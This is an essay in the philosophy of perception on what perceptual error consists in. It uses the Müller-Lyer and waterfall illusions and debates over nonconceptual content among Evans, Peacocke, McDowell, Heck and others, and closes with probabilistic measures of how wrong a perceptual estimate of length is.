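# Nonconceptual Content and Perceptual Error

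## What it is for perception to get something wrong

The Müller-Lyer figure is a drawing of two equal lines that look unequal. Franz Carl Müller-Lyer published it in 1889, and it has become the textbook example of perceptual error, in which someone sees a thing in good light and with healthy eyes but still gets one of its properties wrong. Philosophers disagree about what such an error consists in and how much a creature must be able to think before it can make one.

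### The Müller-Lyer figure

The two lines each have a pair of short fins at each end. On one line the fins splay away from the shaft, and on the other they fold back over it, as on an arrow. The line with the splayed fins looks longer.

People have been measuring the size of this error for over a century. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, describe how the anthropologist W.H.R. Rivers took the figure to the Torres Strait, in work published in 1901. Each person moved a sliding part of his apparatus until the two lines looked equal, and did this ten times. Every Murray Islander in the study left the lines unequal, as someone subject to the illusion would. Rivers found a smaller effect among the islanders than among English adults, though he suspected that the islanders were attending to the task differently.

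Nobody has settled why the Müller-Lyer illusion happens. The Illusions Index's *Müller-Lyer Illusion* gives the three explanations that psychologists discuss most. The fins may act as depth cues, so that the visual system treats one line as farther away and scales it up. The longer overall outline of one half of the figure may raise the estimate of its shaft's length. Or the visual system may confuse the shaft's length with the distance between the tips of the fins. Amir and Firestone note growing support for the idea that several mechanisms produce the illusion.

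The figure became important to philosophers because the illusion persists even when people know about it. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, pointed out in 1983 that one line still looks longer to a person who has watched someone measure them. He took this as evidence that vision works as a module, closed off from the rest of what the person believes. Gareth Evans had drawn a related lesson a year earlier. As Kelly reconstructs it in *What Makes Perceptual Content Non-conceptual?*, the perceptual state is the same whether or not the person believes it, so philosophers ought not to explain it in terms of belief. Kelly also reports a test from Tim Crane. If *p* is the claim that one line is longer than the other, someone can coherently assert "I perceive that *p* but not *p*", but not "I believe that *p* but not *p*".

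Repeated exposure weakens the illusion in people and can abolish it, as *In Perception …*, a post on the Brains Blog, mentions in discussing tests on a parrot named Alex. The experimenters asked Alex for the colour of the bigger or the smaller line. In 32 of 50 tests where a human observer would see the illusion, he gave the answer that fits it, and he gave the reverse answer only twice. After many exposures, he too stopped reporting the illusion. So we can claim only that the lines go on looking unequal to somebody who has merely *learned* that they are equal.

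Amir and Firestone collect evidence of the illusion in other animals besides the parrot, in touch, and in people who were blind from birth and later gained sight. They use it to argue against an influential claim that the illusion is a by-product of culture. The best-known version of that claim attributes the illusion to growing up among right-angled buildings. If Amir and Firestone are right, it is hard to treat the error as a habit of thought that people acquire from a particular education.

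### Illusion, hallucination and false judgement

If the fins stand at right angles to the shafts, the illusion fades or disappears, and the lines look equal, which they are. Philosophers call such accurate perception "veridical", meaning that someone perceives an ordinary object and it appears as it is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) defines an illusory experience as one in which someone perceives an ordinary object and the object appears other than it is, as when a white wall looks yellow in peculiar lighting. The definition doesn't require the person to believe the appearance. In the Müller-Lyer figure, tilted fins make two equal lines look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them and has no false belief about their length.

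In *Misperceiving properties*, Boyd Millar argues that the experience must also represent a property incompatible with one that the object really has. In the Hering illusion, two straight lines look curved, and no line can be both straight and curved. This requirement usefully separates error from omission. Millar describes a small, distant cloud whose size affects how it looks, although the viewer is too far away to see how big it is. On his account, the experience does not represent the cloud's exact size, so it can hardly misrepresent that size. A misperception, then, is a perceptual state that attributes to something a property or magnitude it lacks.

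In hallucination the object itself is missing. A person facing a blank page might have an experience just like that of seeing two unequal lines, but there would be no lines for the experience to be wrong about. Philosophers use the word "hallucination" in a rather artificial sense, for a merely possible experience that its subject could not tell apart from seeing a real object. It need not resemble what drugs or illness cause. Psychologists call the Hermann grid, in which grey spots appear where the pale bars of a grid cross, an illusion. Millar points out that the traditional philosophical account makes it a hallucination, presumably because there are no spots there to misperceive. He also allows for hallucinations that happen to match the scene. Someone might hallucinate a pair of lines exactly like a pair that is in front of her but that she fails to see. An experience can therefore match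 the world without being a perception of it.

The remaining case is a false judgement based on accurate perception. In *The Powers we have by means of our External senses*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought that most supposed deceptions of the senses were of this kind or close to it. A person who accepts a counterfeit coin sees the coin as it is but rashly concludes that it is genuine. A child who takes its reflection for another child behind the mirror does not yet know how light behaves. Reid also did not count mistakes in what he called learned perceptions as deceptions of the senses. He was willing to call the senses deceptive only when a sense organ, the nerves or the brain was disordered, as when someone with badly directed eyes sees double.

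The Müller-Lyer figure, which appeared a century later, fits this scheme badly. It affects people whose eyes and brains are healthy. It is not a rash conclusion either, since the lines still look unequal to people who have measured them and don't conclude that they are unequal. Reid might have classed the illusion as a learned perception, and the explanation by depth cues would give that view some support, but the evidence from newly sighted people in Amir and Firestone's survey counts against it.

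A rough test for telling an illusion from a false judgement is to correct the belief and see whether any error remains. Someone who learns that the coin is counterfeit is no longer in error, but to someone who learns that the lines are equal, one still looks longer. The test is only rough because it depends on which properties perception can represent. If people could *see* a coin as silver, and not just as round, grey and shiny, the counterfeit would count as an illusion. Length is a safer example, since few would deny that people see it.

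### Content, concepts and phenomenal character

Calling a perceptual state "accurate" or "wrong" presupposes that it has content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* explains the term by contrasting a bucket, whose contents are the things inside it, with a newspaper, whose contents are what its stories report. Perceptual content is content in the newspaper's sense, meaning what a state represents or how it presents the world as being. In the Müller-Lyer case, part of the content is that one line is longer than the other.

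The accuracy condition of a perceptual content is how the world must be for that content to be accurate. If a fish looks blue to someone, her experience is accurate in that respect only if the fish is blue. An experience can be accurate in one respect and inaccurate in another. Someone who doesn't realize she is looking into a mirror may correctly see a red fish as red but wrongly see it as in front of her, when it is behind her.

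Some philosophers deny that experiences have accuracy conditions, noting that a thing can mislead without being inaccurate. A car in a neighbour's driveway may lead someone to think wrongly that the neighbour is at home, but the car itself is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Charles Travis holds that experience is similar. It presents a person with part of their surroundings, and error enters only with what the person takes it to be, as when an onlooker sees two people touch hands at a dinner table and wrongly takes them to be lovers. On this view, what people call an illusion is a false "taking", so illusion is hardly distinct from false judgement.

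A person who has measured the lines no longer takes them to be unequal, yet something is still amiss. This is a fair objection to Travis, but it shows only that the error does not lie in the person's settled belief. The error might lie in an experience with an accuracy condition of its own, or in an inclination that the person knows not to follow. David Armstrong and George Pitcher held that an experience is a disposition to form a belief, and someone can keep such a disposition while knowing better than to act on it. Their view has its own problem, because a deaf person who learns from a friend's letter that music is playing next door may be disposed to believe it without seeming to hear a note. Further argument is needed to settle where the error lies, though most recent writers on perception assume that experience has its own accuracy condition.

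One can also accept that perceptual experiences have accuracy conditions but doubt that accuracy is what separates perception from misperception. Adrienne Prettyman, in *Perceptual Precision*, argues that inaccuracy is widespread in ordinary perceptual experience and may even help people discriminate more finely among the properties that matter for action. She would separate perception from misperception by precision instead.

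Concepts are harder to define, since philosophers use the word for several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) uses it for constituents of the contents of thoughts, and treats mastering a concept as a psychological achievement. Kelly offers a possible criterion for that achievement. If someone claims to have the concept *table* but, when shown the same table ten times in the same conditions, sometimes sorts it as a table and sometimes as something else, others have reason to doubt the claim. Telling two things apart while both are in view requires much less. Nonconceptual content is content that a state can have even if its bearer lacks the concepts needed to specify that content. If an infant can see one line as longer than another without having the concept of length, the infant's visual state has nonconceptual content.

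Phenomenal character is what it is like for a subject to have an experience. When someone looking at a snow-covered churchyard takes off her glasses, her experience blurs and so changes in character, but the churchyard does not seem to her to have changed. This suggests that character and content are different notions, however they turn out to be related.

### Two accounts of the error, and one question

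The two main accounts of an illusion disagree about what perceptual error consists in. On the semantic account, it is a mismatch between a state's content and the world. If the state represents the lines as unequal and they are equal, that is enough to make the state wrong. On the phenomenal account, the error depends on phenomenal character or on an inner appearance, an item or felt quality in the perceiver that is supposed to account for how things look. The best-known inner appearances are sense data. When a straight pencil looks bent in a glass of water, sense-data theorists hold that the perceiver is aware of a mental object that really is bent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objects of Perception* explains this view in setting out the argument from illusion, the traditional argument for it.

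The claim that a creature or a machine "registers" a misperception is also ambiguous. It may mean that the system is in a state that is wrong, that it detects the error, or that it represents itself as being in error. Alex's answers suggest that he saw the lines wrongly, but they leave open whether anything in him was sensitive to the mistake, let alone whether he could think of it as a mistake. All three are true of a person who measures the lines with a ruler and remarks that her eyes are misleading her. The three should be assessed separately, because a system might be in error without detecting it, or detect the error without representing itself as being in error.

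Alex the parrot illustrates why the first is already difficult. A visual estimate of length can be off by a little or a lot, as the settings on Rivers's sliding box were, and a parrot may well form such estimates without any concept of length. Whatever carries the estimate in the parrot's brain also need not be longer for the line that looks longer. Can a state that needs no concepts and varies by degree be wrong about a property that nothing inside the perceiver has?

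## Nonconceptual content and when it is accurate

Gareth Evans introduced the notion of nonconceptual content in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). His main example was hearing a sound from the left as coming from the left. According to Bermúdez and Macpherson's *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience*, Evans thought this requires an auditory signal that both varies with the direction of its source and guides behaviour. When a rat swims to the place where it hears a sound, the signal has spatial content for the rat, and Evans saw no need to credit the rat with a concept of direction.

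Evans did not count such a state as a conscious experience unless it fed into a system that could think and reason with concepts. He cited people with blindsight, who report seeing nothing in part of the visual field but guess well above chance about what is there. Bermúdez and Macpherson think these patients can't use the information in deliberation because they do not experience it, rather than the reverse, and that nothing follows about creatures that have no reasoning system. Most of the later discussion concerns conscious perception.

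### The conceptual constraint

According to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the conceptual constraint, a specification of what someone thinks or says should use only concepts that the person possesses. If a man believes that his car is in the driveway, an arrangement of particles ultimately makes his belief true, but nobody would report him as having a belief about particles. Two ideas support the constraint. The first is that a specification should be faithful to how the person apprehends the world, and the second is that how a person apprehends the world depends on which concepts she has. Nonconceptualists usually accept the first idea, but they deny that concepts limit what someone can apprehend, at least in perception.

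In *The nonconceptual content of experience*, Crane calls a state's content nonconceptual if something can be in that state without having the concepts that properly characterise the content. In his simplest example, a tree's seventy rings carry the information that it is seventy years old, though the tree has no concept of a year. A person needs that concept to believe that she is seventy. Thinking about Vienna may be the same thing as having a certain pattern of brain activity, and people can do it without any concept of that pattern. This doesn't make the thought's content nonconceptual, because a proper characterisation describes how the state presents the world, and so mentions Vienna but not the brain.

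### States or contents

In 2000 Richard Heck pointed out that Evans's followers had conflated two claims, and he later redrew the distinction between them in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?* The state view is that someone can be in a perceptual state with a certain content even if she lacks the concepts for specifying it. The content view is that perception and belief have different kinds of content.

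Someone could accept the state view and reject the content view. Robert Stalnaker, for instance, treats the content of any state as the set of possible worlds, or ways things could be, in which the state is accurate. On his theory, seeing that a cup is yellow and believing that it is yellow can have exactly the same content, though only the believer needs the concept *yellow*. An attraction of this theory is that people can believe just what they see. Defenders of the content view have to explain how an experience can be a reason for a belief whose content is of another kind. John McDowell, the best-known conceptualist, thinks they can't, because he holds that only conceptual states stand in rational relations to one another, but Heck disagrees.

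Bermúdez and Josefa Toribio doubt that the state view can be held without the content view. Bermúdez asks why belief should require concepts and perception should not, if the two have the same kind of content. A defender might cite their different roles in the mind, but would then have to explain why one role requires concepts and the other doesn't. Citing the phenomenal character of perception doesn't help either, since it is unclear why a state should require concepts merely because there is nothing it is like to be in it. Toribio argues from the demand for faithfulness, which is that a specification of content must capture how a creature apprehends the world. If the creature has no concepts to apprehend the world with, nobody can properly ascribe conceptual content to it. If her argument works, the state view implies the content view.

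I think the argument is a weaker objection to Stalnaker than it seems. He apparently gave up the demand for faithfulness when he chose sets of possible worlds as contents, since few believers have any grasp of them. Sanhueza Rodríguez (2021), in *Nonconceptualism and content independence*, defends the state view differently. He says that even if it entailed the content view, the two would still be distinct claims. The entailment also fails for philosophers who deny that experiences have content, because they can still hold that perceiving requires no concepts. This is a fair defence of the distinction, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to explain perceptual error as a mismatch between content and the world, since a state without content has no accuracy condition.

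Schmidt (2015), in "Nonconceptual Content", a chapter of *Modest Nonconceptualism*, argues that participants in the debate should ask which concepts a perceiver has to exercise, not just which she possesses. An adult who knows what a rectangle is may see one without using that knowledge. Schmidt also defends the step from nonconceptual states to nonconceptual content, arguing that a theory of perception must account for both how things appear and how experience justifies belief.

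If someone is in a state that has an accuracy condition, and she lacks the concepts needed to express that condition, she can be wrong about something she has no concept of. The state view is enough for this kind of error, so its dispute with the content view matters less here than one might expect. The content view matters when we ask what such an accuracy condition looks like.

### Scenario content

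Christopher Peacocke has given the most developed answer. In *Scenarios, concepts and perception* (1992), he proposed specifying one basic kind of perceptual content by saying which arrangements of the perceiver's surroundings would make it correct.

We choose an origin in the perceiver's body and axes such as left to right, back to front, and down to up, so that we can pick out points around her by direction and distance. For each point that she can just tell apart from its neighbours, we say whether there is a surface there and, if so, give its orientation, solidity, hue, brightness and saturation. A complete assignment is one way of filling the space, or a filling for short. Her experience rules out most fillings but not all, because her eyesight has limited sharpness and she can't see behind her. The set of fillings it leaves open, *S*, is its content. If *f* is the way the space around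 her is really filled, the experience is accurate just when *f* belongs to *S*.

A baby looks at a red ball hanging sixty centimetres in front of her at eye level. The centre of the ball is at (0, 60), measured in centimetres to the right and centimetres forward from a point between her eyes. She sees where the ball is, but not to the millimetre. If her experience allows every way of filling the space around her in which a round red surface has its centre within about a centimetre of (0, 60), then it is accurate, because the actual scene is one of these.

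If a prism in front of her eyes shifts the apparent direction of everything ten degrees to the right without changing apparent distance, the ball will look as if it is at about (10, 59). Every filling that her experience leaves open has a red surface there and only air straight ahead. The ball is still straight ahead, so the actual scene is not in the set and her experience is inaccurate. If she reaches for the ball, her hand will probably go too far to the right.

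This verdict doesn't depend on what the baby can think. We need the concepts of a centimetre, a direction and an angle to describe the set of fillings, but she doesn't need them to see the ball to the right. Peacocke made a related point about units, that people see an object as being a quite definite distance away, but not as being so many inches rather than so many centimetres away. Hot air can cause the same kind of error as the prism. *Nonconceptual Modes of Presentation* (García-Carpintero, 2006) discusses an example of Peacocke's in which a distant aircraft appears in the wrong direction because the light has passed through unevenly heated air. The experience of the Müller-Lyer figure is also inaccurate, because every filling it leaves open has one shaft longer than the other, while the lines on the page are equal.

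The example shows that a perceptual state can have an accuracy condition even if the perceiver has no concepts. The geometry doesn't establish whether the baby's state represents the world *for her* or only for the theorist who describes it with coordinates.

Peacocke thought that scenarios leave something out. A square standing on one corner can look like a tilted square or like an upright diamond. These experiences differ, but they have the same scenario content, because the space around the viewer has the same surfaces in the same places either way. He therefore added a second layer of nonconceptual content, which he called proto-propositional content and which includes properties such as symmetry. Someone who sees the figure as a square perceives its symmetry about the lines that bisect its sides, and someone who sees it as a diamond perceives its symmetry about the lines that bisect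 its angles. Neither viewer needs the concept of symmetry to do this. Michael Tye thinks there is a simpler explanation, that one viewer's experience represents the figure as tilted and the other's represents it as upright.

### Fineness of grain

None of this establishes that human perception has nonconceptual content. The argument that philosophers have discussed most starts from how much detail people can see. Evans asked whether anyone could seriously suppose that people have a separate colour concept for every shade they can tell apart. The argument runs as follows.

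1. Someone can see the difference between two very similar shades of red, call them red27 and red29.
2. A faithful specification of her experience of each has to mention that particular shade.
3. Unless she is an expert on colour, she has no concept of red27 or of red29. She judges both simply to be red.
4. So she has experiences with contents that she lacks the concepts to specify.

The same gap allows experience to be wrong even when judgement is right. Suppose a chip of red27 looks red29 because of its background. The viewer correctly judges that the chip is red, but her experience attributes to it a shade that it lacks. She therefore misperceives its colour even though every judgement she makes about it is true.

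Thorsten Hansen and colleagues found a small error of this sort in 2006. They showed people a picture of a banana on a grey background and asked them to adjust the banana's colour until it looked grey. People made it slightly blue, and when the banana really was grey, it still looked yellowish to them. Their familiarity with bananas seems to have caused the error. This might suggest that concepts were part of the experience, but Fiona Macpherson argues that they need not have been. Knowing about bananas may cause someone to experience a certain yellow, but a person who had never heard of bananas could have exactly the same type of experience.

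McDowell replies that the viewer does have the concept. She may have no word for red27, but with the chip in front of her she can think of it as *that shade*. Such demonstrative concepts are as fine-grained as the experience. On McDowell's view, when she then judges that the chip is red, she moves from a more determinate conceptual content to a less determinate one.

Sean Kelly and others object that a concept has to be reusable. If a viewer has a concept of *that shade*, she should be able to use it after the chip is gone, and to recognise the shade if it comes back. This is Kelly's re-identification condition, which he applied in his test with the repeatedly sorted table. Memory for colour is coarser than the ability to tell colours apart, so a viewer can see the specific shade red27 and, moments later, be unable to say whether a new chip is red27 or red29. If the condition is right, she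 perceived the shade without having a concept of it.

Conceptualists can resist the condition. Bill Brewer would revise it, and Philippe Chuard argues that none of several versions is necessary for having a demonstrative concept. I have some sympathy with this. It is reasonable to expect someone with the concept *table* to sort tables consistently, but less obvious that a momentary thought about *that shade* must leave her with a lasting ability.

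Other objections to McDowell don't depend on memory. Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, points out that anybody who thinks *that shape* must have the general concept *shape*, and it is implausible that people need this concept to see shapes. One person may think of a figure as *that rectangle* and another as *that straight-sided figure*, though they see it in exactly the same way. If the demonstrative concepts gave the content of their experiences, the experiences should differ too. Peacocke considers whether the conceptualist could drop the general concept and rely on a bare *that*. A museum visitor may look at a vase and think "That is beautiful", meaning its colour and not its shape. Peacocke argues that the way she perceives the colour determines what she is thinking about, so the conceptualist has to presuppose the perceptual content he was trying to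 explain.

Heck and Joseph Levine similarly argue that a person can think of a colour as *that colour* because she sees it, so the seeing must come first. Brewer answers that the explanation isn't causal. On his view, experiencing a colour sample just *is* entertaining a content in which *that shade* figures, so neither comes before the other. This answer is consistent, but it gives no independent reason to think the two are identical.

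Even if McDowell is right about demonstrative concepts, blocking this argument against conceptualism does not establish conceptualism. Conceptualism requires that a perceiver could not see what she sees unless she could conceptualise it. Annalisa Coliva and Bermúdez both note that this is much harder to show than that she *can* conceptualise everything she sees.

As stated, the nonconceptualist's argument is about which concepts a perceiver has, so it supports only the state view. Heck calls it a complete non sequitur to conclude from this that perception has a different kind of content, and suggests a more generous reading of Evans. An object that looks blue always looks a particular shade of blue, whereas the concept *blue* groups many shades together. On this reading, Evans was pointing to a difference in how perception and thought represent colour, and that difference would remain however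 many colour concepts someone had.

### A shade never met before

McDowell's demonstratives work best when the object really has the colour the viewer sees. Heck recognised that illusions might be a problem for them.

Suppose someone looks at an object and, because of the lighting or a quirk of her visual system, it looks a shade that nothing in nature has. Her experience represents the object as having that shade, so it is inaccurate. On McDowell's theory, the content of her experience must contain the demonstrative concept *that shade*. A demonstrative concept needs something to refer to. She can't get the reference from the object, which is a different colour, or from memory, since she has never experienced the shade before. So she lacks the concept, even though her experience represents the shade.

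The object has a colour, so one could try saying that *that shade* refers to its real colour. But then the experience would be accurate, and the theory would no longer count it as an illusion.

John Bengson, Enrico Grube and Daniel Korman answered Heck in 2011 with a new framework for conceptualism. As Schmidt describes it, what people ordinarily call a perceptual experience consists of two conscious states, an experience with content and a state of sensory awareness, which has no content and relates the person directly to certain properties. If sensory awareness relates the viewer to the strange shade, *that shade* can refer to it even though the object in front of her is not that color.

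Schmidt objects that a person who looks at a coloured object doesn't find herself in two distinguishable conscious states, one of experience and one of awareness. I am less sure that this refutes the reply, since a single conscious episode might have parts that its subject can't tell apart. I think the problem with the reply is that it requires the viewer to be directly aware of a property that nothing in view has. A conceptualist who wanted perception to be an openness to the surroundings may not like that. Still, the reply shows that Heck's argument isn't decisive. If the argument does succeed, it shows that the viewer lacks a concept, which again supports the state view without settling what kind of content the experience has.

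### The waterfall illusion

After someone has watched a waterfall for a minute or so, the rocks beside it seem to drift upwards and also to stay where they are. In 1988 Crane argued that this illusion shows that perceptual content can't be conceptual.

Crane argues that the content of the viewer's experience is not conceptual. Her experience represents the rock as both moving and not moving, which is a contradiction. Conceptual content is the kind that people can judge or believe, and nobody can believe a contradiction. The viewer has the concepts of moving and staying still and can use both to describe what she sees, so the argument doesn't depend on her lacking a concept. If Crane is right, the illusion bears directly on what kind of content perception has.

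People sometimes believe contradictions they haven't noticed. Gottlob Frege, from whom this tradition gets its idea of conceptual content, believed an axiom that turned out to be contradictory. So Crane needs the narrower claim about belief, that nobody can believe a contradiction as plain as "this rock is moving and it is not moving".

Hugh Mellor replied to Crane in the same year, roughly by dividing the content in two. The viewer sees the rock as moving, and she sees it as still, but she doesn't see it as *both moving and still*. Similarly, someone can hold two conflicting beliefs without believing their conjunction. If this is right, the illusion involves two contents, each consistent in itself, and each could be conceptual.

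It is hard to decide between these descriptions by introspection. In Crane's favour, both appearances concern the same rock at the same moment, and the viewer notices that they clash. A person who notices such a clash between two of her beliefs normally gives one up, but the viewer can't make either appearance go away. Like the Müller-Lyer figure, this shows that perception doesn't respond to reasons as belief does, but it doesn't show that the clash lies within a single content. I think Mellor's reply leaves Crane's conclusion unproven.

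The illusion is also awkward for Peacocke, though his theory is nonconceptualist. Suppose a scenario covers a second or two, so that it can include motion. No way of filling the space over that time makes the rock both change its place and keep it. If the experience has a single contradictory content, the set of fillings it leaves open is therefore empty. Seeing an impossible staircase in an Escher drawing would yield the same empty set, so the two experiences would have the same content, which they plainly do not. Peacocke could avoid this result by dividing the content as Mellor does, but then the illusion would no longer count against conceptualism.

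### Infants, animals and maps

Peacocke came to regard a simpler argument as the most important one. Human infants and many animals seem to perceive much of what adults perceive, such as a brown tree in green grass. But they lack the concepts needed to specify what they see, so the content of their perception is nonconceptual. If adults share that content, then some adult perceptual content is nonconceptual too.

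Whether infants have concepts depends on what having a concept requires. Renée Baillargeon, a developmental psychologist, let infants get used to a screen that swung through 180 degrees. She then placed an object behind it, and the infants paid renewed attention when the screen seemed to pass through the place where the object was. If having the concept of an object only requires telling objects apart from their surroundings and having the right expectations about them, these infants may well have it. Bermúdez and Macpherson hold a much more demanding view, on which having a concept requires being able to give reasons for applying it, and only creatures with language can do this. On that view, the infants have no concepts. The argument therefore works only on the demanding view. Its first step also concerns only which concepts a creature lacks, so it needs something like Toribio's argument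 to reach a conclusion about the kind of content.

Heck argues more directly for the content view, starting from the mental maps that people use to find their way around. Beliefs have structure. Someone who can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* can typically also think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*. Evans called this the generality constraint, and Heck takes conceptual content to be content whose structure explains why people have this ability. A mental map of Boston has no such structure. One could list everything it indicates in sentences, but there would be no right order for the list or right way of dividing it up. There is also no map that is the negation of someone's map of Boston, and none that represents that either her map or her husband's is correct. Heck concludes that a map has a different kind of content, which he calls a spatial distribution, and thinks that the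 content of vision is similar. Jacob Beck uses the generality constraint to argue that representations of analogue magnitudes, such as rough estimates of length or number, are nonconceptual too.

One could accuse Heck of confusing a representation with its content. A state without sentence-like parts might still have a proposition as its content, just as a sentence in red ink need not be about anything red. Toribio defends Heck in *Compositionality, Iconicity, and Perceptual Nonconceptualism*. She argues that philosophers ascribe contents to explain what people and animals do, and already accept that the structure of thoughts is a guide to the kind of content thoughts have, so they can hardly object when Heck reasons the same way about perception. This seems to me the best case for the content view, though it is only as strong as the psychological evidence that vision works more like a map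 than like a list.

If Heck is right, a perceptual error often cannot be reduced to a single false claim. A map that puts a museum one street too far north also misplaces it in relation to the station, the river and many other things around it, and none of these mistakes can be singled out as the error. Peacocke's test for accuracy also does not distinguish large errors from small ones. If the prism had shifted the ball's apparent position two centimetres to the right instead of ten, the actual scene would still have fallen outside the set and the baby's experience would still have been inaccurate, although her hand would probably have landed on the ball.

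## Graded representations and degrees of error

A theory of perceptual error should be able to distinguish large mistakes from small ones. Calling perception "graded" can obscure this distinction because the word has three uses. A perceptual state may represent a magnitude that lies on a continuum, such as a length. It may represent that length more or less accurately. It may also be more or less precise or confident.

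A representation can have degrees of error without degrees of confidence, or the reverse. A digital kitchen scale can be slightly or badly wrong about a weight, but its display doesn't show how uncertain the reading is. Someone peering into a dark room may be 70 per cent confident that a light is on, although the light is either on or off.

### Analogue representation

Philosophers often describe the perception of magnitudes as analogue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fred Dretske held that a representation carries the information that something is *F* in digital form if it carries no further information about that thing, apart from what follows from its being *F*. If it always carries more, the form is analogue. The sentence "The upper line is longer" carries its information in digital form, while a drawing of the two lines carries it in analogue form, because the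 drawing also shows how much longer the upper line is and which way it slopes. Some nonconceptualists use this contrast to separate perception from belief.

Dretske's definition doesn't require a continuum. "The upper line is red and dotted" carries the information that the line is red in analogue form because it adds that the line is dotted. Other philosophers use "analogue" for something like a mercury thermometer, whose column gets taller as the temperature rises. Part of this idea, as Ned Block explains in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), is that degrees of difference in the representation correspond to degrees of difference in what it represents. Beck argues in *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception* (2023) that the perception of magnitudes often has analogue contents, and has them partly because the states that carry those contents are analogue too. The carrier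 might be a neuron's firing rate, which could rise with the length of a line.

Beck's case that such states are nonconceptual rests on Evans's generality constraint, which requires that a thinker be able to recombine her concepts. In *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought*, Beck (2011) uses evidence from cognitive science to argue that some mental states don't recombine in this way. Much of perception follows Weber's law, on which a creature's ability to tell two magnitudes apart depends on their ratio. For example, suppose a bird can tell two sticks apart only if one is at least a tenth longer than the other. It can register that a 100 mm stick is shorter than a 120 mm stick, and that a 105 mm stick is shorter than a 125 mm stick. But it can't register that the 100 mm stick is shorter than the 105 mm stick, which anyone with concepts of all four lengths could think.

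A conceptualist might answer that the bird has rougher concepts. If it has one concept, *about 100 mm*, for both of the shorter sticks, there is no thought about their difference that it should be able to think. But the bird can't tell 105 mm from 110 mm either, so by the same reasoning one concept should cover those two lengths as well. The bird would then have a single concept for 100 mm and 110 mm, even though it can tell them apart. The conceptualist could let the concepts overlap, but would then have to explain which one the bird applies to the 105 mm stick. Beck's argument holds up fairly well against this reply, and it applies to the kind of state that can be wrong about a length by some amount.

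### Two estimates of one line

Suppose a line is 100 mm long. States A and B both represent it as 108 mm, but A has a standard deviation of 4 mm and B has one of 16 mm. The standard deviation measures how widely each state spreads its estimate around the centre. If both estimates are normally distributed, about 68 per cent of A's probability lies between 104 and 112 mm, while the same share of B's lies between 92 and 124 mm.

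Both centres are 8 mm too high, so the two states are equally wrong if error is measured by distance from the truth. A logarithmic score, however, ranks B above A. This score is the natural logarithm of the probability density that a state assigns to the true length (the height of its bell curve at that point), and a higher score is better. At 100 mm the density is about 0.0135 for A and 0.0220 for B. The truth lies two standard deviations from the centre of A but only half a standard deviation from the centre of B.

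For a state with centre *m* and standard deviation *s*, the score at the true length *x* is

−ln(*s*√(2π)) − (*x* − *m*)² / (2*s*²).

The squared term penalises a centre that is far from the truth relative to the spread, and the logarithm penalises the spread itself. When the centre is 8 mm off, the state with the best score has a standard deviation of 8 mm.

Other reasonable measures put A ahead:

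| Measure | State A | State B | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the centre from the truth | 8 mm | 8 mm | Neither |
| Logarithmic score | −4.31 | −3.82 | B |
| Probability within 2 mm of the truth | 6% | 9% | B |
| Probability within 10 mm of the truth | 69% | 42% | A |
| Average squared distance from the truth | 80 mm² | 320 mm² | A |

The logarithmic score is a sensible way to grade a state as a basis for bets or cautious action, but it is a poor measure of misperception. A third state, centred at exactly 100 mm with a standard deviation of 40 mm, scores about −4.61. This is worse than A's score, although the third state's best estimate is right and A's is 8 mm too long. The third state scores worse because it is vague, which is a fault in an estimate but doesn't thereby attribute to the line a length it lacks.

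Distance from the truth is a better measure of that fault. However, it works only if each state attributes a length of 108 mm to the line, which is doubtful for B, since B assigns nearly as much probability to 100 mm as to 108 mm. We have to know what length a state represents the line as having before we can measure its error.

### Exact, tolerant and probabilistic contents

Suppose the content of A is that the line is exactly 108 mm long. That content is false, but hardly any perceptual estimate matches the true value exactly. Nearly all perception of length would therefore count as misperception, and the Müller-Lyer figure would not be a special case.

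If the content is instead that the line is *about* 108 mm long, we need to specify how far from 108 mm the length can be. With a tolerance of one standard deviation, A represents the length as between 104 and 112 mm, which is false, and B represents it as between 92 and 124 mm, which is true. With two standard deviations, A's range is 100 to 116 mm, which just includes the true length. A third option is to take the whole probability distribution as the content, but it is hard to say what would make a distribution true, since the line has only one length and the distribution assigns probabilities to many.

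Peacocke's scenarios are tolerant contents, and the obvious way to set the tolerance is by what the perceiver can tell apart. This standard isn't arbitrary, and psychologists know how to measure it. It implies that poor eyesight protects people from error, which is right up to a point, since someone who sees a line only as "somewhere around ten centimetres" has committed herself to less. The Müller-Lyer figure is more of a problem. If someone sees one shaft as between 100 and 116 mm and the other as between 92 and 108 mm, the shafts could be equal without either range being wrong, yet one still looks longer to her. A defender of ranges should add that her experience also represents one shaft as longer than the other, and that this content is false however imprecisely she sees each length.

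One can also describe a range as a determinable property, meaning a less specific one, as red is less specific than scarlet. Block (2018), in *If perception is probabilistic, why doesn't it seem probabilistic?*, discusses this proposal for orientation. Cells in the visual cortex that respond most to a vertical grid also respond to grids tilted by up to 30 degrees. If experience represented only that the grid has some orientation in that range, people wouldn't see it *as vertical*, and they do. A narrower range avoids this result but leaves the cells' responses to the other tilts unexplained. Block's objection is a good one against inferring a tolerance directly from the activity of single neurons, but it doesn't count against a tolerance based on what the whole perceiver can discriminate.

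Another reply identifies perceptual error with systematic bias and treats random scatter as noise. The Murray Islanders' settings of Rivers's apparatus presumably varied from one attempt to the next, but they all erred in the direction of the illusion. Suppose that someone's separate estimates of a 100 mm line scatter with a standard deviation of 4 mm. The average of sixteen independent estimates will then have a standard error of 1 mm, so an average of 108 mm would be strong evidence of bias. (This is scatter between estimates. The standard deviations of A and B belong to single states, and a system could have either kind of spread without the other.)

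Psychologists usually want to explain the bias in an illusion, but perceptual error can't consist only of bias. Bias is a property of a series of estimates made under certain conditions, and the baby with the prism may look at the ball only once. A single estimate that is 8 mm too long by chance is still an error. Block seems to assume this when he discusses the idea that the brain draws one estimate at random from a distribution. He objects that this "would predict widespread illusion", and such illusions would come from noise.

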